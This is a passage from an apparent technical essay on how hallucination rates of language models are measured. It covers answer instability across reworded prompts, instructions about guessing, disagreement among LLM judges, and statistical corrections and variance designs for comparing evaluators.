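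Google DeepMind released a larger test of this kind on November 24, 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) put 544 elementary text and image prompts to 18 models. The tasks include counting the mugs without steam in a picture and listing the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four closely related tasks. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strictest score requires 16 correct answers per family, from four attempts at each prompt.

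The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% on the strict family score, which requires a model to be right every time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the family score, according to Faisal. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, also among the top five, got 80.5% on the family score, about 12 points below Astra, although the two models were less than 2 points apart on single attempts.

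Astra's two scores also indicate roughly how its errors are distributed. If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, Astra would have completed only about 70% of families without a mistake. It completed 92.4% without a mistake, so its errors must be concentrated in the few remaining families, where roughly three in ten answers were wrong.

The results are of little use for measuring factual errors, because Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception, such as miscounting objects. They also selected the original prompts partly because at least one of five earlier models had failed them at least once in four attempts, so the test overstates how often models fail on everyday tasks. The variants in a family can differ in objects or layout as well as wording. A model may fail a variant because that variant is harder, so the family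 score reflects differences in difficulty as well as unstable answers.

Repeating questions over a longer period can reveal problems that several runs in one day would miss. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers and data scientists at the UK charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The audit covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. The team assessed repeated responses to 22 questions by hand, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when the team reworded the question. The others were factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility.

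Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the central misinformation about the more sensitive topics. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. More often, models presented outdated information as current, or gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

Reading the answers by hand is a strength of this design because a fact checker can distinguish changes in phrasing from changes in substance. The design is less suited to estimating a hallucination rate. Seventy daily answers to one question provide a lot of information about that question but almost none about others, and each of the 22 questions makes up 4.5% of the set. An overnight change in an answer may come from random sampling, a new model version, different search results or a change in the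 facts. Asking each question several times on the same day would help separate random variation from the other causes.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Evaluators have often checked only whether rewording the prompts changes a model's overall score, and found that it hardly does. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) examines individual questions. It uses the term *prompt multiplicity* for cases where different prompts produce similar accuracy but different answers to particular questions.

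Two measures describe how answers vary across reworded prompts. *Ambiguity* is the share of questions in a benchmark for which at least two of the prompts lead to different answers. *Self-consistency* is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer to a single question.

Suppose an evaluator asks a multiple-choice question with ten different prompts, and the model chooses B eight times and C twice. Of the 45 pairs of prompts, 29 give the same answer, so the self-consistency is 0.64. Ganesh and colleagues classify a question as *prompt-sensitive* if this figure is below 0.8 and as *prompt-agnostic* otherwise. If the model had chosen B nine times, 36 pairs would give the same answer and the question would just qualify as prompt-agnostic. The question would count towards ambiguity in both cases, because one different answer is enough.

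Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on eight benchmarks. They shuffled the answer options for some benchmarks and the worked examples in the prompt for others. For Wiki-FACTOR, they had a language model paraphrase the text. They took the option to which each model assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer, rather than having the model write one out. This procedure involves no random sampling, so the change in the prompt is by far the most likely reason for a changed answer.

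The table gives results for the largest model they tested from each family. Med-HALT consists of medical questions, and TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions.

| Model | Med-HALT accuracy (± standard deviation across prompts) | Med-HALT ambiguity | TruthfulQA accuracy (± standard deviation across prompts) | TruthfulQA ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 29.0% ± 0.4 | 52% | 20.1% ± 1.3 | 23% |
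| Pythia-12B | 28.2% ± 0.4 | 50% | 20.3% ± 0.9 | 20% |
| Bloom-7.1B | 28.5% ± 0.6 | 56% | 23.2% ± 1.3 | 18% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 61% | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 22% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31% | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17% |
| OPT-30B | 28.3% ± 0.4 | 50% | 22.6% ± 0.9 | 23% |

On Med-HALT, accuracy varied by less than half a point for five of the six models. But for five of the six, at least half the questions got different answers from different prompts. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but Llama2's ambiguity was about twice as high.

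An average can stay stable because changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they could have on WikiFact. Switching from one wrong option to another doesn't affect accuracy either. A model that picked among four options at random would score close to 25% on every run of a long test, but would change its answer to nearly every question at least once over ten runs. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that the models were in effect guessing on much of Med-HALT, and accuracies near 30% fit that explanation.

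Ambiguity tends to rise with the number of prompts, so an ambiguity of 50% doesn't mean that half the answers change each time someone rewords the prompt. If each prompt had an independent 5% chance of producing a different answer to a question, ambiguity would be about 10% with two prompts and 40% with ten. Readers can therefore compare ambiguity between studies only if the studies used the same number of prompts. Self-consistency doesn't change with the number of prompts in this way, which makes it the better measure for comparing evaluators.

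The difference between stable and unstable errors matters to users. One Med-HALT question concerns drug treatment for a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options, while Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark records one error for each model. A doctor who asked Llama3-8B twice might notice the contradiction, but asking Llama3-8B-Instruct again would make its wrong answer look more reliable.

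Ganesh and colleagues argue that common techniques for detecting hallucinations pick up inconsistency rather than incorrectness. They tried four techniques on three benchmarks. The detection scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six. The techniques therefore detect some errors, but less reliably than they detect inconsistency. This suggests that the check by Kalai and colleagues, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree, can remove errors that change between answers but not errors the model repeats.

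Retrieving documents for the model reduced errors overall, but rewording a question could change which document the search software found, and the answer changed with it. Evaluators who test models with web search can therefore expect individual answers to vary for reasons unrelated to the model.

In the Med-HALT results, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 points between prompts, so two evaluators who shuffled the options differently would usually report accuracies within about 1.2 points of each other. But they could still disagree about which medical questions the model gets wrong. A developer who wants to correct particular errors, or a hospital that cares about particular topics, therefore needs results from several prompts.

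The study used multiple-choice questions, which give a model no chance to hedge or abstain, whereas people normally ask chatbots open questions. Ganesh and colleagues avoided open answers because these require a judge, which would add its own errors. They did not check whether the automatic paraphrases preserved the original meaning. The models date from 2021 to 2024 and have at most 30 billion parameters, so today's leading models may be much more stable on the same questions. Even within the study, the Instruct version of Llama 3 had much lower ambiguity on Med-HALT than the other large models.

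### Rewording compared with rerunning

Faghih and colleagues address some of these limits. They included open-ended questions and tested models ranging from small open-weight ones to recent OpenAI models such as GPT-5.4-Mini. A language model wrote alternative versions of each question, and other models checked that the meaning was the same. Human annotators agreed with that check on 97% to 98% of the question pairs they reviewed.

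In a controlled comparison, four models answered questions from three benchmarks in seven wordings each, five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two wordings of a question were more likely to get different verdicts than two runs of one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, verdicts differed 17.2% of the time between wordings and 6.6% of the time between runs. An evaluator who repeats only the original prompt will therefore underestimate how often users get conflicting answers. A panel of judges marked the open answers in both cases, so some of each figure may be due to the judges.

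Faghih and colleagues define a question's *accessibility* as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. Suppose model X answers every question correctly in 80% of its wordings, while model Y answers 80% of the questions correctly in all wordings and the rest in none. Both average 80% accuracy. Given five wordings of a random question, X is almost certain to get at least one right but has only a 33% chance of getting all five right. For Y, both probabilities are 80%. Among 118 pairs of real models with nearly equal average accuracy, these two probabilities ranked the models in opposite orders about half the time.

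On 55% of TruthfulQA questions, the median model was right in some wordings and wrong in others. On SimpleQA, the share was only 6%, mostly because these models failed most questions in every wording. A low share of unstable questions can therefore mean that a model's answers are consistently right or consistently wrong.

A benchmark's original wording can also misrepresent how a model usually behaves. For a median of 15% of TruthfulQA questions, the original wording gave the opposite result from most other wordings. *Measured or Real?* (2026) points to the same problem in a multiple-choice science test. It tested 15 models with 32 prompt configurations, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. For every model, a single configuration measured the relative difficulty of the questions with a reliability of at most 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging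 all 32 raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.

When verdicts change independently from question to question, the changes tend to cancel out in a large test. With 3,000 questions and 17.2% of verdicts changing in either direction, two error rates would typically differ by only about 0.8 points. But a change to the instructions applies to every question, so it can push many answers in the same direction. That may be why the institutes' different prompts moved Llama's SQuAD 2.0 score by up to 9.4 points in the 2024 pilot, far more than shuffling the options moved any Med-HALT score.

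### Instructions about guessing

Instructions that encourage or discourage abstention are the clearest example of a prompt change that shifts results in one direction. In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its Artificial Analysis rate from 25% to 98%. Chance would typically move the original rate by about 0.7 points (its standard error), roughly a hundredth of that increase.

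Evaluators' prompts rarely differ this much, but a smaller difference would also matter. Suppose another prompt made GPT-5-mini attempt 10 more questions in every hundred, and one in ten of the extra answers was right, as in the experiment. Wrong answers would rise from 20.8% to 29.8% of all questions, and the Artificial Analysis rate from 25% to 36%, but accuracy would rise by only 1 point. Two evaluators could therefore agree closely on a model's accuracy and still publish very different hallucination rates because one prompt encouraged answering slightly more.

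An instruction to guess can also change comparisons between models, because it has little effect on a model that already answers everything. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini got about as many SimpleQA questions wrong as o4-mini, which almost never abstains. If GPT-5-mini is the model OpenAI calls gpt-5-thinking-mini, almost all of its advantage over o4-mini on wrong answers came from abstaining more often, and one sentence in the prompt removed that advantage. A difference in instructions therefore acts like a laboratory bias that does not cancel when an evaluator subtracts one model's rate from another's.

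Even a single evaluator may use different instructions for different tests. Artificial Analysis instructs models to answer only if confident on AA-Omniscience, but for HLE-Diamond it uses the official prompt, which asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. A cautious model might abstain on AA-Omniscience and guess on HLE-Diamond, although both tests count toward the same overall ranking.

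Evaluators could run the same questions once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that lets the model abstain, and publish both sets of counts. This would double the cost of a test that they now run only once, but readers would learn much more about hallucinations than they would from a second run with the same prompt.

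## How judges differ and how their errors change the rate

Two evaluators can publish different hallucination rates for the same responses because their judges disagree about which responses are false. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave three judges the same 511 responses by OpenAI's o3-mini. The responses were summaries, answers and short business descriptions based on supplied documents, a set-up known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 responses as hallucinated (5.7%), o3-mini itself flagged 64 (12.5%), and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 (18.4%).

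A judge can pass a false response or flag a correct one. *Sensitivity* is the share of false responses that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct responses that it passes. In a grounded test, "false" means unsupported by the document. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A judge that flips a coin or flags every response scores 50%.

### Five ways to judge a response

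For short factual questions, evaluators usually give a language model the question, the response and one or more reference answers, and have it label the response. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini in this way on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The judge labels a response "unknown" if it doesn't answer the question. Otherwise, it compares the response's core facts with the reference answers and outputs yes or no, with a one-sentence reason. Exact-match software would cost less to run, but it could reject "Washington" when the reference answer is "Washington, D.C."

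Five doctoral students labelled 100 of the TriviaQA responses, and their majority verdict matched GPT-5-mini's on 99. In the other case, the judge mistook a wrong, off-topic response for a refusal because it contained the words "I don't know". The method also inherits any gaps in the reference answers, such as a list that includes Truman but not Ridgway. The judge is instructed to reject responses that add factual errors, but the reference answers often can't reveal such errors, so it has to rely on its own knowledge.

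Judges can differ more about what counts as an answer than about which answers are right. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) had two models judge the same 2,000 responses by Llama 2 7B to HalluLens's short questions. Llama 3.1 70B excluded 233 responses as abstentions or unverifiable, and Qwen2.5 72B excluded 511. Of the responses each judge kept, Llama 3.1 marked 93% as wrong and Qwen2.5 marked 90%. But as a share of all 2,000 responses, wrong answers came to 82% with Llama 3.1 and 67% with Qwen2.5.

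The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), used for Vectara's leaderboard, is a trained classifier, meaning a model that has learned a single task from labelled examples. It scores how well an article supports a summary. The open version that Vectara used in 2025 has only 110 million parameters, so it can check thousands of summaries with little computing power. It outputs scores without explanations, and Vectara keeps most details of its training confidential.

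Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, tested HHEM on four collections of summaries with human labels. Its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8% and ranged from 52.6% to 76.6%. The lowest figure, from FaithBench, is somewhat unfair because FaithBench's creators chose articles on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed. But HHEM reached only 64.4% on summaries from RAGTruth, even though its training data included part of that collection. Much larger models did somewhat better without special training. GPT-4o had the best average, at 77.4%.

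Tamber and colleagues also developed FaithJudge, in which a language model, o3-mini, judges whether a summary of an article contains a hallucination. The judge is given the article and, as labelled examples, other models' summaries of it in which human annotators have marked each hallucinated passage and rated its severity. On FaithBench, it flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that annotators considered clearly hallucinated (81% sensitivity) and passed 176 of the 203 that they considered consistent (87% specificity), for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Without the examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy was at most 68.8%.

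Those figures exclude 151 borderline summaries, such as ones that add a true fact the article doesn't mention. If all of these count as hallucinations, FaithJudge's sensitivity drops to 72%. The method also works only for articles that already have annotated summaries, so using new articles means paying annotators again. Keeping the same public articles is cheaper but increases the risk of contamination.

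Evaluators often split long answers into claims and search for evidence on each one, as HalluHard does. In LongWiki, the long-answer test in HalluLens, a language model extracts the claims, software retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a judge decides whether the passages support each claim. When Agnimo and colleagues ran LongWiki, Mistral 7B's responses contained an average of 39 claims.

This method can fail at every step. A claim such as "he was dismissed in April" has no clear meaning if the splitter doesn't replace "he" with a name. If the search misses the right passage, a true claim counts as unsupported. The final score can also mislead. LongWiki's score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a quota of 32. A response with ten claims, all supported, scores only 0.476, which Agnimo and colleagues would count as an error because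 it is below 0.5.

Splitting a summary into claims doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. When Tamber and colleagues gave HHEM separate claims, its average balanced accuracy rose from 65.8% to 67.1%. GPT-4o's was 73.0% on claims, compared with 77.4% for its best prompt on whole summaries. One possible reason is that false alarms accumulate. If a judge correctly passes 98% of supported claims, and a summary fails when any one claim fails, a fully supported summary with ten claims has about an 82% chance of passing.

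Human annotators receive the same material as the other judges, along with written guidelines, and often mark the exact words they object to. They are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, reports that people who rate qualities such as a summary's faithfulness typically reach a *Krippendorff's alpha* of 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among the students who labelled trivia answers was above 0.85 on a similar scale. Tamber and colleagues noticed clear mistakes in FaithBench's human labels. Such mistakes usually make a good judge look worse than it is, because some of its correct verdicts are counted as errors.

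### From judge errors to a published rate

Suppose a share p of a model's responses is truly false. The judge catches some of these and also flags some correct responses by mistake, so:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The table applies this to three invented judges that each mark the same 1,000 responses, of which 100 are false.

| Judge (invented) | Sensitivity | Specificity | False responses flagged | Correct responses flagged | Observed rate |
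|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.90 | 0.98 | 90 | 18 | 10.8% |
| Harsh | 0.90 | 0.85 | 90 | 135 | 22.5% |
| Lenient | 0.50 | 0.99 | 50 | 9 | 5.9% |

The true rate is 10% in every row. The harsh and accurate judges catch the same number of false responses, and the harsh judge's rate is twice as high only because it flags more correct responses. The accurate judge comes close to the true rate partly by luck, since its 18 false alarms roughly offset the 10 errors it misses.

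Specificity matters most when hallucinations are rare. If only 1% of responses were false, the accurate judge would report 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the responses it flagged would actually be correct. It would report 2% even for a model that never made a mistake. A very low published rate therefore limits how often the judge can have flagged correct claims. OpenAI could report that 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong only if its judging procedure flagged no more than about 0.8% of correct claims.

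Judge errors also shrink the measured differences between models. If a second model has a true rate of 20%, the accurate judge would report 19.6%, the harsh judge 30.0% and the lenient judge 10.8%. The lenient judge's figure for this model is the same as the accurate judge's figure for the first model, which makes half as many errors. The better model still has the lower rate under each judge, but the true gap of 10 points becomes 8.8 points with the accurate judge, 7.5 with the harsh judge and 4.9 with the lenient judge. The reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models.

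A judge can overstate the hallucination rate on one test and understate it on another. Of the 599 clear-cut summaries in FaithBench, 66% were hallucinated, but FaithJudge flagged only 58% of the 599. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag about 20% of summaries on a test where 10% were hallucinated. Its false positives and false negatives would cancel out at a true rate of about 42%.

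If an evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards to the true rate. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the harsh judge, this is (0.225 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75, which gives the correct 10%.

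The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is close to guessing, because the denominator approaches zero. With HHEM's 52.6% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, the denominator would be 0.052, and a one-point error in the observed rate would become a 19-point error in the corrected rate. The formula can also give an impossible result. If a model's observed rate under the harsh judge were 12%, the corrected rate would be −4%, which would mean that chance had lowered the observed rate or that the judge's specificity on this test was higher than 0.85.

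Even with a good judge, a precise correction requires many human labels. FaithJudge's specificity was estimated from 203 summaries, so its standard error is about 2.4 points. At a corrected rate of 10%, the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity alone would give a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 16%, however many new responses the evaluator tested.

The most common problem is probably that evaluators measure sensitivity and specificity on one set of responses and apply them to another. Subtle errors are harder to catch than crude ones, and a newer model may make more of the subtle kind. If an evaluator takes the accurate judge's specificity to be 0.95 when it is really 0.98, the formula turns the observed 10.8% into 6.8%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

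Evaluators can avoid this problem by having people check random samples of both flagged and passed responses from the test itself. If 40% of the harsh judge's flagged responses and 1.3% of its passed responses are false, the true rate is 0.225 × 40% + 0.775 × 1.3%, or about 10%. The preprint on scoring rules did this only for ambiguous responses. Checking passed responses takes more work because few of them are false.

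### Where judges agree and where they don't

The best evidence that the choice of judge hardly matters comes from TriviaQA. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview grade a small Llama model's answers to 200 questions, using the reference answers. Each pair of judges agreed on 97.9% to 98.8% of the answers, and each judge marked between 30% and 33% of them wrong.

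Gemini's safety filter skipped nearly 30% of the questions, and the comparison left these out. If people disagree more about sensitive questions, the agreement figures are slightly too high. A 2% disagreement would also matter more for a stronger model, which makes fewer errors. If one judge marked 4% of a model's answers wrong, another judge that differed on 2% of all answers could report an error rate anywhere from 2% to 6%.

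The results for an AI dental hygiene coach look very different. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) built two versions of the coach by training the small models Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on synthetic examples. Each version responded to the same 200 scenarios. Five judges then decided, without a reference answer, whether each response presented an invented or unsupported claim as fact.

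| Judge | Granite coach flagged | Qwen coach flagged | Average of the two | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 1.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 11.5% | 14.0% | 12.8% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19.0% | 17.3% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 3.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39.0% | 30.3% | 17.5 |
| Average of the judges | 13.8% | 19.3% | 16.6% | 5.5 |

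The full range of 3.5% to 39% reflects differences among both judges and coaches. Changing the judge moves the average rate by as much as 26 points, while changing the coach raises it by 5.5 points, or by only 2.5 points excluding GPT-6.1 Sol. All five judges ranked the Granite coach ahead, but with 200 responses per coach, gaps of one to four points could easily be due to chance. DeShong and colleagues concluded that the comparison did not separate the two coaches.

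GPT-6.1 Sol measured a gap of 17.5 points between the two coaches, while the other judges measured gaps of 3.5 points or less. If GPT-6.1 Sol's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both coaches, the true gap would be at least 17.5 points, apart from sampling error, and the other judges would be barely better than guessing. The alternative is that GPT-6.1 Sol was harsher on something particular to the Qwen coach's responses. Eleven of those responses reached the length limit and mostly ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text, but they could account for at most 5.5 points of the gap.

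Such broken responses are useful for checking judges when no expert labels exist. Two versions of the Qwen coach that DeShong and colleagues trained produced 35 of them between them. Claude flagged 18 of the 35 and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 17, but the Granite judge flagged only 2. The very low hallucination rates from the Granite judge therefore probably reflect missed errors rather than good coaching. No dental expert has graded the responses, so nobody knows which judge's rates are closest to the truth.

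Comparisons between methods can stay similar when the judge changes, even if the rate doesn't. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 hallucination detectors, which estimate how uncertain a model is about a response. To check the results, they replaced the Llama judge on HalluLens with the Qwen judge and used it on the same responses. In nine combinations of test and model, the detectors' rankings under the two judges correlated at 0.906 to 0.995.

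But for Mistral 7B's long answers, the two judges gave the same label to only 72% of responses. The Llama judge labelled 89% of these answers as errors, so labelling every answer an error without reading it would have matched that judge more often than the Qwen judge did. The Qwen judge was more lenient, and if every disagreement went in that direction, it would have labelled about 61% of them as errors. A researcher choosing a detector could have used either judge, but a buyer's impression of the model would have been very different depending on which judge produced the error rate.

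### Does a reference answer explain the difference?

TriviaQA and the dental hallucination flags fit the explanation that judges agree when they have a reference answer and disagree when they have to decide for themselves what is true, but other results don't.

The dental judges also scored each response for correctness from 0 to 1, this time with a reference response. Their average scores for the Granite coach ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, a spread of 22 points, compared with 18 points for the hallucination rates they gave the same coach without a reference. The two commercial judges, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol, ranked the responses only slightly more similarly on correctness (a correlation of 0.58) than on hallucination (0.51). The reference responses were long pieces of coaching feedback written by Claude, so judges still had to decide how much of that feedback a good response should repeat.

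Judges can also disagree with each other when they have the evidence. On LongWiki, the two judges disagreed even though they saw the same claims and retrieved passages. Gemini and Llama both had the source documents and human-labelled examples, but one flagged 29 of o3-mini's responses and the other flagged 94.

In MÖVE, Dalerci and colleagues compared GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 as judges on 200 samples per measure. Their agreement on factual correctness, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 for answers to questions and 0.55 for summaries. Agreement on faithfulness was 0.51. Dalerci and colleagues attribute the higher agreement on answers to their being shorter and more constrained than summaries, which leaves judges less freedom.

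This suggests a better explanation, that agreement depends on how much the judge has to interpret. When the reference answer and the response are both short, there is little to interpret. With a long reference answer or a retrieved passage, the judge must still decide whether a paraphrase is close enough, whether an inference is fair and which omissions matter. Judge quality may also affect agreement. The TriviaQA agreement would be about 0.95 on a chance-corrected scale, well above MÖVE's 0.68 for question answering, but two of MÖVE's three judges, GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, are older and weaker models. None of these studies had the same judges mark the same responses with and without reference answers, which would be a direct test.

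For now, readers have reason to trust the judge more in a closed-book test with short answers than in a test of summaries or long answers, except on whether the model abstained. In the HalluLens results for Llama 2 7B, judges agreed closely on the error rate among attempted questions but disagreed about how many questions the model attempted.

### Running one judge again or replacing it

Scores can vary more between judges than between runs of the same judge, so evaluators who defend a judge by showing that it gives nearly the same results when rerun may miss the larger source of variation. Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini score the same samples ten times, then compared its scores with those of the other two judges. A typical sample's score had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 between runs, depending on the measure, and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges. The standard deviation was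 two to four times as large between judges as between runs, and the variance roughly 5 to 17 times as large.

In ISO 5725 terms, the judge had good repeatability, but its bias relative to other judges was much larger than its random error. Faithfulness scores averaged 0.898 from Mistral Large 3 and 0.823 from GPT-4o Mini, which gave the lowest score on 90% of the samples. Dalerci and colleagues read the cases with the biggest disagreements and found that GPT-4o Mini rejected an answer unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. The judges were in effect applying different definitions of "faithful".

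Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran a similar comparison on a different kind of judgment. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that task. At temperature 0, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 tasks (76%).

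These figures probably overstate the problem for factuality tests. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate, and most of the tasks involved taste or skill, such as writing and coding. On knowledge questions, fewer than 5% of either judge's verdicts went against the majority. But both judges came from the same developer, and judges from different developers might agree less. With only 29 tasks, the 95% interval for the two judges' agreement runs from about 58% to 88%.

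Neither kind of consistency shows that a judge is right. Two judges that each miss the same half of all false responses would agree perfectly, but the rate they produced would be far too low. For this reason, DeShong and colleagues use agreement only to screen judges, discarding any that disagree with the commercial judges more than the commercial judges disagree with each other. They leave accuracy to a final comparison with experts, which they have not yet carried out.

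### The judge's own prompt

The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of model. Tamber and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 72B two published prompts for detecting hallucinations in whole summaries. On summaries of meetings, its balanced accuracy was 68.8% with one prompt and 83.4% with the other. No prompt was best for every judge. On FaithBench, Llama 3.3 70B did better with the prompt that had given Qwen the lower score, scoring 66.6% against 58.8%.

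Those prompts differed in substance, but rewording alone can also change verdicts. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tested it on ten tasks with both judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Each majority came from 20 runs, so chance may explain some of the changes where the runs were almost evenly split, but probably not all of them.

Counting changed verdicts doesn't show whether a new prompt makes the judge stricter overall or just less consistent. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two. Exam boards use item response theory, a statistical method, to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here, the responses being judged take the place of the students, and several versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the exam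 questions.

The statistical model gives each response a quality value that is the same for every version of the prompt. Each version has its own thresholds for how good a response must be to earn each rating, and its own value for how sharply the judge distinguishes good responses from bad ones. If a version makes the judge stricter, its thresholds rise. If it makes the judge less discriminating, responses of very different quality get the same rating. Choi and colleagues calculate how widely quality varies among responses with the same rating, and accept a judge if the coefficient of variation of this spread across prompt versions is below 10%.

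Some researchers test a judge by changing its prompt only in trivial ways, with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, and compare it with human raters only after it passes. They regard a prompt with a new structure as a different measuring instrument that needs its own test. By that standard, two evaluators who use the same model as a judge but write their own instructions are using different instruments. A published rate should therefore include the judge's name and full prompt.

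### Favouring a judge's own model family

A judge that favours its own model family would be a more serious problem than one that is equally strict with every model, because favouritism can reverse a ranking. Earlier research reviewed by DeShong and colleagues found that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to prefer it. Later work linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, so other models that write in a similar style would also benefit.

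Recent tests on tasks closer to factuality have not found a clear effect. None of the five dental judges met the researchers' criterion for favouring its own family. The Granite judge flagged few responses from either coach, 3.5% of Granite's and 4.5% of Qwen's. The Qwen judge flagged more of its own family's responses than of Granite's. Dalerci and colleagues also found no significant favouritism in any of their three judges after allowing for differences in quality.

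The counts published by Tamber and colleagues allow another check, because each of their three judges also served as a model under test.

| Model under test | Flagged by o3-mini | Flagged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Flagged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

After adjusting for how strict each judge is and how often each model hallucinates on average, Gemini flagged about 5 more of its own 511 responses than expected, o3-mini about 2 fewer and Llama about 8 fewer. The largest of these differences is 1.5 percentage points, while the strictest and most lenient judges differ by more than 9 points on average.

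These checks can rule out strong favouritism but not weak favouritism. Dalerci and colleagues had only 40 samples from each judge's own model for each measure, too few to detect a bias of a few points. Many leading models now score so close together that a few points would be enough to change their order. Favouritism probably affects results least in tests with short reference answers, where a judge can't reward a familiar style without contradicting the reference. In tests of long answers, evaluators can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a developer whose models are not in the comparison.

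## Splitting the variation and deciding what to repeat

Questions, runs, prompts and judges can all change a hallucination rate, and an evaluator with a limited budget has to decide which to repeat. ISO's basic calculation is little help, because it only separates differences between laboratories from variation within them. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends the calculation to any number of sources of variation.

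Researchers first vary several conditions together and estimate a variance component for each. They then use these components to predict how precise a test of a different size would be, such as one with twice as many questions or three more judges.

Researchers have to choose which sources to vary. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) explains that the right choice depends on how people will use the scores. A developer that always uses the same judge to compare its own models can keep that judge fixed, but a buyer comparing rates from two evaluators needs to know how much changing the judge affects those rates.

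### Crossed designs and interactions

In a *crossed* design, every judge marks every model's responses to every question. If each evaluator instead uses its own judge and its own questions, nobody can tell which of the two caused a difference in their results.

An evaluator with only one judge and one prompt can't measure the judge's contribution to the variation. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short answers against checklists. It got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, yet a standard reliability statistic was almost the same for its verdicts (0.5223) as for error-free ones (0.5231). The statistic mostly reflected how the answers had been constructed.

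A crossed design can also separate a judge's general strictness from how it treats particular models. General strictness cancels out when an evaluator compares two models. But if a judge adds 6 points to model A's hallucination rate and 2 to model B's, the difference between the models shifts by 4 points, which may reverse their ranking. This uneven effect is an *interaction* between model and judge.

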